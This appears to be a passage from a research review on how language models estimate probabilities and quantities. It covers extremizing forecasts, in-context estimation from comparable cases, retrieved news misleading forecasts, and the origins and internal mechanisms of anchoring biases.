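A forecaster asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June isn't given a base rate or a likelihood ratio, and has to choose a set of comparable cases, find evidence and judge how strong it is. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that does this with language models. Several copies of a model separately search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches, often to find a base rate. Individual copies sometimes relied too heavily on an incorrect base rate, an error that can't be fixed by weighting the base rate and the evidence correctly.

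Alur and colleagues argue that language models also hedge, keeping their probabilities too close to 50 per cent. In their example, a model gives 60 per cent to an event whose true probability is 85 per cent. A model may also give 95 per cent to an outcome that is already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected could happen.

Their remedy is Platt scaling, which in this case multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by a fixed coefficient:

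$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \sqrt{3}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A forecast of 70 per cent has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, gives 1.47, which is odds of 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81 per cent. By symmetry, 30 per cent becomes 19 per cent, and 50 per cent does not change. Moving probabilities away from 50 per cent in this way is called extremizing.

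Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If events with a forecast of *p* actually happen with frequency *q*, the expected score is

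$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Extremizing therefore helps only if the true frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one.

| Original forecast | After the correction | The correction helps if the event happens more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No change |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

In the example of an event with an 85 per cent chance and a forecast of 60 per cent, the rule raises the forecast only to 67 per cent. Reaching 85 per cent would take a coefficient of about 4.3.

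On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the correction reduced the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about 6 per cent. Alur and colleagues took the coefficient from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden, so they hadn't tuned it to these questions. A coefficient fitted to ForecastBench lowered the score slightly further, to 0.1071, while one fitted to a different benchmark lowered it only to 0.1104, so the best amount of extremizing depends partly on the questions.

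### What the improvement shows about hedging

The improvement shows that the averaged forecasts were too close to 50 per cent, but averaging can cause this even if no single forecast is too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each correctly says 75 per cent, so their average is also 75 per cent. Someone with both pieces would multiply the ratios, get odds of 9 to 1 and say 90 per cent. Averaging forecasts from copies of a model that run different searches may have the same effect.

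The same correction also improved human forecasts. The forecasts of superforecasters, who have exceptional track records, improved most with a coefficient of 1.72, almost exactly √3. Alur and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback probably makes models hedge. But the correction's success is poor evidence for a cause specific to language models, because it works equally well on human experts.

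Models do not always hedge. On 64 questions from a prediction market, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with its search tool and 0.361 without it, where lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Forecasts that all stayed near 50 per cent could hardly have scored as badly as 0.361, so many of the forecasts made without search must have been confident and wrong. The Platt scaling step may have made them worse.

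Hedging toward 50 per cent also differs from conservatism, which keeps a forecast too close to the base rate. If a conservative model answers 25 per cent to the clinic problem, where the correct answer is 50, extremizing moves the estimate further away, to 13. The √3 rule is exactly right for a model that gives both the base rate and the evidence about 58 per cent of their proper weight, but it can't correct an error in only one of the two weights.

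### A newer forecaster that Platt scaling made worse

By contrast, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Platt scaling worsened the forecasts of a system that combined GPT-5.1 with news search, raising its Brier score by 1.7 per cent, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs lowered the score by 6.6 per cent, and James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls estimates together, lowered it by 0.9 per cent. If the scaling again moved forecasts away from 50 per cent, GPT-5.1's forecasts were not too cautious overall and may have been slightly too extreme.

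The papers' findings may differ because they tested different models. GPT-5.1 came out after the earlier system was tested, and a newer model may hedge less. A disagreement between rival groups or benchmarks can't explain the difference, since Alur worked on both papers and both used ForecastBench. But the papers differ in other ways too, so they can't show that hedging has declined.

Averaging is at least as plausible an explanation. The earlier gain came from correcting an average of ten forecasts, whereas Yuan and colleagues started from single runs. Random variation widens the spread of single forecasts, making them too extreme. Averaging removes much of this variation and can leave the result too cautious. The best correction could therefore make an average more extreme and a single run less extreme, even for the same model.

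GPT-5.1's runs seem to have varied more than the earlier system's. Averaging ten forecasts reduced the Brier score by 0.0042 in the earlier system and by about 0.0100 with GPT-5.1. For a simple average, this reduction equals the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average, so the typical distance was about 6 percentage points in the earlier system and 10 with GPT-5.1. Applying Platt scaling to GPT-5.1's ten-run averages would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging.

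The two studies also used different questions. Yuan and colleagues used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets, all released between May and July 2026, and gave the two groups equal weight. The uncorrected score for a single forecast was worse in their study (0.152) than in the earlier one (0.118), so the newer questions may have been harder to predict. If a forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 70 per cent of the time on another, a correction that raises them to 80 per cent will help on the first set and hurt on the second.

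Leaked information could also have made extremizing look more useful in the earlier test. When researchers test a model on past questions, its searches may turn up articles that reveal the outcome. A model that finds such a clue but remains cautious will appear to hedge. Alur and colleagues built a system to detect these leaks, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Calculation, prose problems and open forecasts

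Neither base-rate neglect nor conservatism is a serious concern when recent models do the calculation and can show their working. Even a model with 8 billion parameters combined the numbers correctly. A wrong answer is more likely to come from a user supplying a base rate for the wrong population than from the model misapplying Bayes' rule.

For prose problems that state their numbers, a model that reasons before answering is a safer choice than one that doesn't, even a large one. But the evidence for near-perfect performance comes from one reasoning model and eight stories, and it doesn't cover cases where the model must judge for itself how strong the evidence is. The trial experiment found order effects in models released up to 2025. Newer models may still have them, and a simple way to check is to present the same evidence in a different order.

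The evidence on open forecasts doesn't support a general rule that models hedge or that users should push models' probabilities further from 50 per cent. That correction improved one system's averages and probably suits similar systems on similar questions, but raising a different model's single forecast from 70 to 81 per cent could easily make it less accurate.

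## What happens when a model estimates from a few similar cases?

A few similar cases usually make a language model's estimate more accurate, and capable models do more than average the cases. The estimates are least trustworthy for unusual targets, because the cases nearest to an unusual target tend to differ from it in the same direction.

### From a database to an estimate

An estate agent prices a house by looking up recent sales of similar houses nearby. Retrieval-based estimation automates this. Software compares the new case with a database of past cases whose values are known, measuring similarity by, for example, distance on the map or difference in size. It writes the closest few cases and their values into the prompt, followed by the new case without a value, which the model then estimates. The model's parameters don't change. It learns from the examples in the prompt, which researchers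 call in-context learning.

Psychologists have a similar account of human judgement. In an exemplar model, a person facing a new object recalls similar objects and averages their values, giving more weight to the more similar ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the value of a remembered case and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its similarity to the new object. The main alternative is a rule model, in which a person learns how each feature affects the value and applies that rule to the new object.

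People may recall very few cases when they guess a quantity such as an unfamiliar company's revenue. *Naïve Point Estimation*, by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, tested whether people keep a running summary of all the companies they have come across or recall a handful when they need to guess, with short-term memory limiting them to about four. The paper's four experiments favoured the second explanation.

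When a person estimates by averaging four cases, the random error is about half the spread of the individual cases, whether the person has seen 20 companies or 1,000, so more experience doesn't make the estimates steadier. Participants sometimes even guessed values that they knew, when asked directly, to be the least likely. This can happen when most values are either very high or very low, because averaging some of each gives a value in between, where there are few cases.

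A retrieval system has a similar limit by design. A database of a million sales makes it easier to find close matches, but a model that receives only five of them must still base its estimate on five noisy prices.

### Why an average cannot reach an unusual case

Suppose houses in a town sell for exactly 2,000 per square metre, and someone wants to estimate the price of a 300-square-metre house. Few houses are that large, so the five most similar sales are all smaller, at 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 square metres. They sold for between 360,000 and 440,000, with an average of 400,000. The correct estimate for the larger house is 600,000.

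Weighting the sales by similarity hardly helps. If similarity halves with every 10 square metres of difference, the exemplar formula gives 423,000. No set of weights can give more than 440,000, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. This is an extreme form of case-based shrinkage. The shrinkage wouldn't affect a house of 200 square metres, because the similar sales are spread evenly above and below it in size, so a test on ordinary houses would miss the problem.

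A rule can give estimates outside the range of the cases. For example, a straight line through the five sales gives 600,000 for the large house. People can extend rules too. In one experiment, participants learned pairs of bar lengths that followed a hidden formula, then extrapolated well beyond the lengths they had practised on, though they made some systematic errors.

But extending a rule is risky when prices are noisy. If prices scatter around the 2,000 rule with a standard deviation of 20,000, the line's estimate for the large house has a standard error of about 64,000, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from the five sales. That is still much better than using their average, which is 200,000 too low. Above a standard deviation of about 63,000, though, the average has the smaller typical error despite being far too low.

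Someone who already knows that price is proportional to size can do better than either method. They only need to estimate the price per square metre. With a scatter of 20,000, their standard error for the large house is about 13,000.

### Why a few cases deserve only part of the weight

An estimate can also follow its cases too closely. Suppose prices in a city average 2,000 per square metre, and district averages have a standard deviation of 300. Sale prices within a district have a standard deviation of about 520, so the noise variance (270,000) is three times the variance between districts (90,000). Three sales in one district average 2,600.

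Averaging three sales cuts the noise variance to a third, or 90,000, which equals the variance between districts. The shrinkage formula therefore gives half the weight to the average of the three sales and half to the city average, so the best estimate for the district is 2,300. With *n* sales and the same ratio of variances, the weight on the sales average is *n*/(*n* + 3).

| Sales in the district | Weight on their average | Weight on the city average | Best estimate if the sales average 2,600 |
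|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 2,150 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 2,300 |
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 2,462 |
| 30 | 91% | 9% | 2,545 |
| 100 | 97% | 3% | 2,583 |

The two examples need opposite corrections because the estimate for the large house is too close to an average and the estimate for the district isn't close enough to one. Avoiding both errors requires information about how price depends on size and what houses cost in the rest of the city, which a plain average of the cases leaves out.

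### Do models average, copy or learn a rule?

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave twelve language models examples without explaining what the numbers meant. In the linear tests, each prompt contained 50 examples with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and the outputs followed a hidden linear formula. The models always beat crude strategies such as answering with the average output or picking an earlier output at random.

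When only one of three features mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of ordinary linear regression. GPT-4's error was 2.26. A random forest, a standard method that predicts by averaging outputs from its training data, had an error of 5.32. Claude 3 Opus could hardly have come so close to linear regression by averaging or copying examples, so it must have used something like the rule relating the feature to the output. Both models also consistently beat a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the most similar examples.

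These results are weaker evidence about unusual targets, because Vacareanu and colleagues drew the examples and the new case from the same distribution. With a single feature and 50 examples, the new case would fall outside the examples' range only about 4 per cent of the time. The models also struggled when the outputs came from randomly generated neural networks, which follow no simple formula.

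In practice, people usually explain in the prompt what the numbers mean, so a model can use knowledge from its training as well as the examples. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tried to separate these two sources. By "retrieval" they mean recalling knowledge from training, not fetching cases from a database. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict used-car prices, insurance costs and students' chances of admission from 10, 30 or 100 examples. One version of the prompt named the features, such as mileage, and another used labels like "Feature 1". A third kept the names but replaced the examples' true values with random numbers.

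Naming the features improved accuracy most when the models had ten examples. With 100, the named and anonymous versions were about equally accurate. A sensible estimator would show the same trend, since outside knowledge should matter less as cases accumulate. In the district example, the city average should get 23 per cent of the weight with ten sales and 3 per cent with 100. But accuracy alone can't show whether the models gave outside knowledge the right weight.

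The examples with random values gave the worst results, and 100 of them gave worse results than ten. The models were therefore using the values in the examples, not just the topic and format. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because 100 cars with prices unrelated to mileage are some evidence that mileage doesn't matter in this market.

The estimates also depend on the order of the examples, which is harder to justify. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples from lowest value to highest, the average prediction rose, and when they reversed the order, it fell. They suspect that the models were continuing the sorted pattern, though a pull toward the last values in the prompt would produce the same result. GPT-4 performed well with ten sorted examples but became markedly less accurate with 100. A retrieval system that lists comparable sales by price could introduce this error by accident.

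These language models are now old. Newer evidence that in-context learning can go beyond averaging comes from UNICON, a model that processes numerical data instead of text. Wu, Yu and Yang (2026) trained it on 20 sources of data on subjects such as rivers, traffic and weather, as described in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*. To make a forecast, UNICON receives examples from the same system, each pairing a series of past readings with a later outcome. A simple exemplar model would average the outcomes, weighted by similarity. Given the same five examples, UNICON beat that average on all nine test systems.

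Wu and colleagues also changed the examples while keeping the question fixed. Similar examples gave the best forecasts, and randomly chosen ones came second. Forecasts were worse with no examples, with outcomes attached to the wrong histories, or with random numbers in place of the readings. UNICON therefore depends on the relation between history and outcome in the examples, not just on having examples.

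In three fields absent from the training data, one similar example gave most of the benefit of five. One example covers every location in the system, so it contains many pairs of histories and outcomes, which helps explain why. UNICON's results show that a model can learn more from a few cases than just their average, but they can't establish what a chatbot does with five house sales.

### House prices from comparable sales

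Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, asked three language models to price 1,000 homes in each of four housing markets. Prompts with ten comparable properties worked better than prompts with three, and prompts with none worked worst. The best prompt included five properties chosen for location and five for similar features.

The table shows the average percentage error with that prompt. It also includes a nearest-neighbour average of comparable properties and LightGBM, a conventional machine learning method trained on thousands of properties from the same market.

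| Method | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 32% | 18% | 41% |
| Average of comparables | 21% | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| LightGBM | 14% | 26% | 16% | 11% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were clearly more accurate than the average in Barcelona and slightly more accurate than it in King County. The smallest model was less accurate than the average in every market.

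In Beijing, no language model was more accurate than the average, which was itself a poor estimate. GPT-4o mini's errors there averaged 41 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points. If the model had overestimated some homes and underestimated others, many of its errors should have been close to zero. Nearly all its estimates must therefore have been too high, or nearly all too low.

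Geerts and colleagues attribute the poor results to strong price trends. When prices have risen or fallen since the comparable sales, the sale prices are all too low or all too high, and averaging them can't correct this. The large house has the same problem because its comparables are all smaller. Llama 3.1 70B could make some use of information about the trend: adding a short report on the city's recent price movements cut its error from 40 to 33 per cent.

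The models were also far too confident. When asked for a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the price, GPT-4o mini gave ranges that contained it 1 per cent of the time in Beijing and 26 to 40 per cent of the time in the other three markets. Giving too much weight to a few noisy sales would produce ranges like these, but there are other possible causes. All three models date from 2024, so newer models may do better on both counts.

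Software can also correct the average explicitly. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal*, Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network (not a language model) to take a weighted average of comparable sales and multiply it by a learned factor between 0 and 2. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.5 would turn 400,000 into the correct 600,000.

They also varied the number of comparables in a simpler version that used only the weighted average. In four of five areas, with few comparables, letting the network learn which sales to use worked better than taking the nearest ones on the map. In the fifth, Porto Alegre in Brazil, adding comparables made the estimates worse. In that dataset, 30.5 per cent of the properties had the same price as their nearest neighbour. Copying the neighbour's price works well on such data, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model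 has learned what makes a house valuable.

Another approach, from *Make Still Further Progress* (Liu, Zhou and Ye, 2025), prompts a language model with the true values of the nearest cases and several conventional models' predictions for both those cases and the new one. The language model can then favour the conventional models that did well on similar cases. This could help with the large house if one of them had learned how price depends on size, but not if they all averaged past sales.

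### Severe floods and high rivers

Extreme outcomes are rare, so the cases most similar to an extreme one will often be milder. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on damage from Hurricane Harvey in Texas. The models classified the damage in each 500-metre square of a map as low, medium or high. The prompt described the square and up to three neighbours within a kilometre, and included each neighbour's true damage level and a model-written explanation. Adding these neighbours improved every model's overall score and accounted for most of the system's gain.

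The models still identified only 35 to 59 per cent of the squares with high damage, compared with 67 per cent for a conventional model trained on the same kind of data. A pull toward milder neighbours would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. Huang and colleagues measured the neighbours' contribution with a score that combines all three damage levels, so the neighbours could have either helped or hurt the models' estimates of high damage. The system's final check can only lower a rating, but it reduced the share of high-damage squares found by just 1 to 3 percentage points.

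UNICON's river forecasts had a similar weakness. On rivers in Central Europe, it was less accurate than a specialist model during high flows and more accurate during low ones. For a set of rivers in Chile, a language-model agent designed a correction that moved each forecast toward the river's current flow, which made UNICON more accurate than the specialist model. The original forecasts had probably given too little weight to the river's current state, though the comparison doesn't establish whether the retrieved examples were the reason.

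Measuring the pull directly would take a more controlled experiment. Nafar and colleagues, Popelier and colleagues and Wu and colleagues all varied the number of cases, but their main results combine ordinary and unusual targets. A better test could use an invented product, so that the model can't already know its price, and a pricing rule set by the experimenter. For a target outside the range of the cases, the pull would be

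$$\text{pull} = \frac{\text{true value} - \text{estimate}}{\text{true value} - \text{average of the cases}}$$

A model that applies the rule perfectly scores 0, and one that averages its cases scores 1. In the house example, the similarity-weighted estimate of 423,000 scores about 0.88. The experimenter would place some targets just outside the range of the cases and others far outside it, and would vary the number, spread and order of the cases. Targets inside the range would check whether the model can do the task.

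The experimenter should also vary the amount of noise in the cases. If the cases follow a simple rule exactly and the prompt states the form of that rule, any pull is an error. With noisy cases, some pull may be justified, so the experimenter would have to compare the model's estimate with the best one the cases allow. Stating the exact rule in some prompts would show whether a model fails to work out the rule or fails to apply it.

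### Past volatility as a guide to the next press conference

Cases can also improve the general level of a model's estimates without helping it tell one target from another. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how volatile interest rates would be the day after press conferences by the European Central Bank. The model read each transcript and simulated 30 traders, who each forecast interest rates. Collodel used the spread of their forecasts as the prediction. A second version of the prompt added the market's volatility before and after the three previous conferences.

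On a sample of 90 conferences, the past figures reduced the average error by about 27 per cent, from 0.045 to 0.033 percentage points. The improvement was largest for ten-year rates, where the error fell by 41 per cent and a strong tendency to overestimate volatility almost disappeared. For two-year rates the error fell by 19 per cent, but the estimates went from 0.020 points too high on average to 0.018 points too low.

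The past figures didn't significantly change how well the model ranked the conferences from calm to volatile. It seems to have used them to estimate how much rates usually move, and the transcript to identify which conferences were unusual. This is sensible because the three past cases contain no information about what the bank has just announced.

The past figures may have helped mainly by putting the predictions on the right scale. Collodel measured volatility as the gap between a real market's daily high and low, which isn't the same quantity as the spread of 30 simulated forecasts. A useful comparison would be the error from averaging the past figures without a language model.

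### When retrieved news misleads a forecast

Forecasting systems often retrieve news articles instead of past cases with known values. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was written.

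The news helped in some categories and hurt in others. All four models answered more finance questions correctly with the news, and GPT-4.1 improved from 10 out of 25 to 17. On entertainment questions, three of the four models did worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 17 to 10. Across all 150 questions, GPT-5's total rose from 94 to 99, while the other models each got three to six fewer right. These overall changes are small enough that they could be mostly chance, but the individual mistakes show how retrieved text can mislead a model.

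One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model correctly answered no, reasoning that the index was near a level it would struggle to pass. With excerpts about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, it answered yes. On another question, headlines about a possible rise in US tariffs on China to 150 per cent changed the model's answer from a correct no to a wrong yes. A yes required the tariffs to be in force by a deadline, and speculation that they might rise was weak evidence that this would happen.

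A third question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model made a forecast about the wrong event.

In the stock market and tariff errors, the model gave a few recent reports more weight than a longer record, much like trusting three local sales over the citywide average. Giving the excerpts less weight would have helped. For the MATS question, the excerpts should have had no weight, and the remedy is a better search.

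Search greatly improved the forecasts of Alur and colleagues' system, whose models ran their own searches. News helped much less when Karkar and Chopra searched with the text of the question and passed the results to the model. The search method may be one reason for the difference, but the two tests also used different questions and models.

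## Are these biases inherited from people?

Language models may have learned some of these biases from human text, but the evidence for this is weaker than the resemblance between models and people suggests, because a model can make the same error as a person for a different reason. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and more than one could apply to the same error.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
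|---|---|
| Models copy biased human text | Models err on the same topics and in the same direction as people, and different training text produces different biases |
| Models infer sensibly under uncertainty, as people often do | The pull is stronger when the model is less sure or the number is more informative, and it disappears when the number is random |
| The pull is a by-product of how models represent and predict numbers | Even meaningless input has an effect, and disabling certain parts of the model removes it |

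### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Base rates are a problem for the copying explanation. People often neglect base rates, but all the models in Jhang's Experiment C combined them with the evidence almost perfectly. The training text also contains textbooks that solve such problems correctly, so perhaps the models copied those instead of the mistakes. But if copying can produce either result, it doesn't explain why models get one problem right and another wrong.

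GPT-4 and GPT-4o also differed from people in the newsvendor experiment. They adjusted their orders to the cost much less than people did, and moved them toward the latest demand figure much more. A model that had simply learned to order as people do should have been closer to them in both respects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct comparison of human and model errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. On average, the models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise.

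That correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome of each question is the same for every model. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

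To compare models with people, Spiro sorted questions into five topics and calculated the average error for each. The averages for human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' averages. The forecasters couldn't have got these errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited them from human text.

With only five topics, the correlation isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and it depends heavily on the technology questions. People and models both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 points on these questions, but only 16 of them were from before ChatGPT. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Shared outcomes are also a problem, because if several technologies that looked promising happened to fail, people and models would both seem too optimistic about technology even if neither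 had learned from the other.

For questions resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' biases, but also that the change may be noise. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two periods, and the later period had only 60 questions, against 199 in the earlier one. Spiro used the same model averages for both comparisons. If those averages pool all the questions, they mostly reflect the earlier outcomes, which would raise the first correlation more than the second.

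### Have human forecasters picked up the models' errors?

Models could also influence people. Spiro tested this with 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, comparing the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it was also moving toward the correct answers as news came in, and the models' forecasts were often in the same direction.

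Spiro found no significant influence from the models after controlling for the movement toward the correct answers. When a model's forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community moved an estimated 0.2 points toward it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. A study of this size had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro calculates that detecting one reliably would take about 500 questions.

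Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to a model, since the community was much more accurate than any of the three models. The test covers only about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, before GPT-4o and the other two models existed. It provides little evidence about people who now ask a chatbot for a forecast and have no estimate of their own.

### Does the bias come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

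If models copy their biases from text, researchers should be able to find out which text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, after their initial training on general text (pretraining). They trained each one further, once on its own set of instructions and responses and once on the other model's. They did this with three random seeds, producing twelve models, and scored each on 32 biases, including anchoring.

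The models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by each and compared the groupings with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups, so even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

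Fine-tuning still changed individual biases. The same research group had earlier found that instruction tuning usually strengthens biases, but in OLMo it strengthened one and reversed two others. Some biases were also near zero with one random seed and much larger with another. A single model's anchoring score may therefore be partly due to chance in training.

These results can't establish that the biases come from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so a bias that depends on the pretrained model could come from either. Training the same architecture on different bodies of text would separate the two, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. They also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which some researchers suspect of making models hedge.

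Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that copying human biases doesn't explain which biases will appear or why some seem to be specific to models. They propose that models learn the statistics of their training text accurately but don't check whether the text is a fair sample of the world. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but rarely safe landings, so a model could learn to overestimate the risk of flying from accurate articles, without copying anyone's misjudgement.

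This argument is theoretical and applies best to base rates that a model has to supply itself. It can't explain errors in problems that state the base rate. It also makes copying harder to test, since people who read the same newspapers might form the same wrong belief independently.

### Anchoring is weaker when a model is more confident

A model that reasons sensibly should move less toward an outside number when it is confident. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this on three versions each of Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). The versions were a base model with no post-training, an instruction-tuned model, and a distilled model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

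Owusu and Feldman took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments. One asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They gave each model the question alone, then with "The slot machine stopped on 64" in front of it, and then with 79 in place of 64. They read the probabilities that each model gave to nine possible answers rather than having it write one. For the Gandhi question, the answers ranged from 64 to 79.

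The researchers measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any answer when there was no anchor, and accuracy as the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. They measured the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved from some answers to others. Six models, 50 questions and two anchors gave 600 measurements.

Higher confidence predicted more resistance to the anchor. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the anchor shifted about 4 percentage points less probability. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence, accuracy had no significant effect (p = 0.48). A model that was confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as one that was confidently right. The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

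Confidence predicted anchoring more strongly after post-training. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, confidence hardly predicted anchoring. It did predict anchoring within each base model, though the evidence for Qwen was marginal. A given level of confidence seems to mean something different in each base model, which hides the relationship when the data are combined.

High anchors also had more effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors moved the average answer in the expected direction for 78 to 86 per cent of questions, but low anchors did so for only 50 to 64 per cent. Since chance would give 50 per cent, some of the movement after low anchors was probably general instability rather than anchoring.

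### What the link with confidence can and cannot show

The results fit the rule for combining two measurements, under which an estimator gives an outside number less weight when it is surer of its own answer. A sensible estimator would therefore resist an anchor even when its own confident answer was wrong, because it can't take account of a mistake it doesn't know about.

But a slot machine's number carries no information about the answer, so a model should ignore it however unsure it is. Sensible inference therefore explains why the anchor's pull varies with confidence, but not why such a number has any pull.

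It may have been reasonable for the models to treat the number in the Gandhi question as a hint, since both anchors are plausible ages and the prompt doesn't explicitly say that the slot machine is irrelevant. That doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B followed even the numbers that Jhang's prompts described as random.

A cruder process that involves no weighing of evidence could also produce the link between confidence and weaker anchoring. Seeing a number might simply double the odds that a model gives it as its answer. An unsure model that gives nine answers a probability of 11 per cent each would then raise the anchor to 20 per cent, a shift of 9 points. A confident model that gives one answer 92 per cent and the other eight 1 per cent each would raise an anchor among those eight to only 2 per cent, a shift of 1 point.

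Owusu and Feldman suggest another possible interpretation, that anchoring in models reflects a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, as in the resource-rational account of human anchoring. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they read the probabilities immediately and didn't vary how much computation the models could do.

### A tendency to repeat what is in the prompt

There is good evidence for a crude process of this kind. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models became more likely to produce any token that had already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probability of such words typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but was usually so low to begin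 with that they remained unlikely answers.

The effect depends on a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Niu and colleagues switched off 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the models answered much as they did without the distracting text. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect for whole sentences across 26 models. This sentence-level effect was weaker in larger models, much as anchoring was on SynAnchors.

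Neither study tested anchoring, which isn't quite the same as repetition. Entrainment makes a model more likely to answer with the anchor itself, whereas an anchored estimate can fall anywhere between the anchor and the original answer. The average answer doesn't show which of the two occurred. If a model answers 100 without an anchor and copies an anchor of 200 a tenth of the time, its average rises to 110, just as it would if every answer moved to 110. Owusu and Feldman included the anchors among the nine possible answers, so either process could explain their results.

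### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Huang and colleagues tried to trace an anchor's effect through a model's layers, the successive stages of computation between the prompt and the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten SynAnchors questions that had already produced anchoring. They ran the model normally, ran it again with a corrupted input, and then restored the original internal values one token and one layer at a time. If restoring a value brings back much of the original answer, that value helped produce it.

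The tokens related to the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and they generally mattered no more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow. But the experiment shows only when the anchor's own tokens stop mattering. A model copies information from earlier tokens to the place where it produces its answer, so the anchor could still affect later layers from there.

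*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* examines both model components and the connections between them. It tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, which the models answer by choosing one of nine lettered options. The control prompt replaces the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same length.

Anchoring still occurred in this format. In the base Qwen model, high anchors raised the average answer by 13 per cent of the range of options, and low anchors lowered it by 11 per cent. A higher probability of repeating the number's token can't alone explain this, because the model has to answer with a letter. The model must somehow connect the slot machine's number to the matching option.

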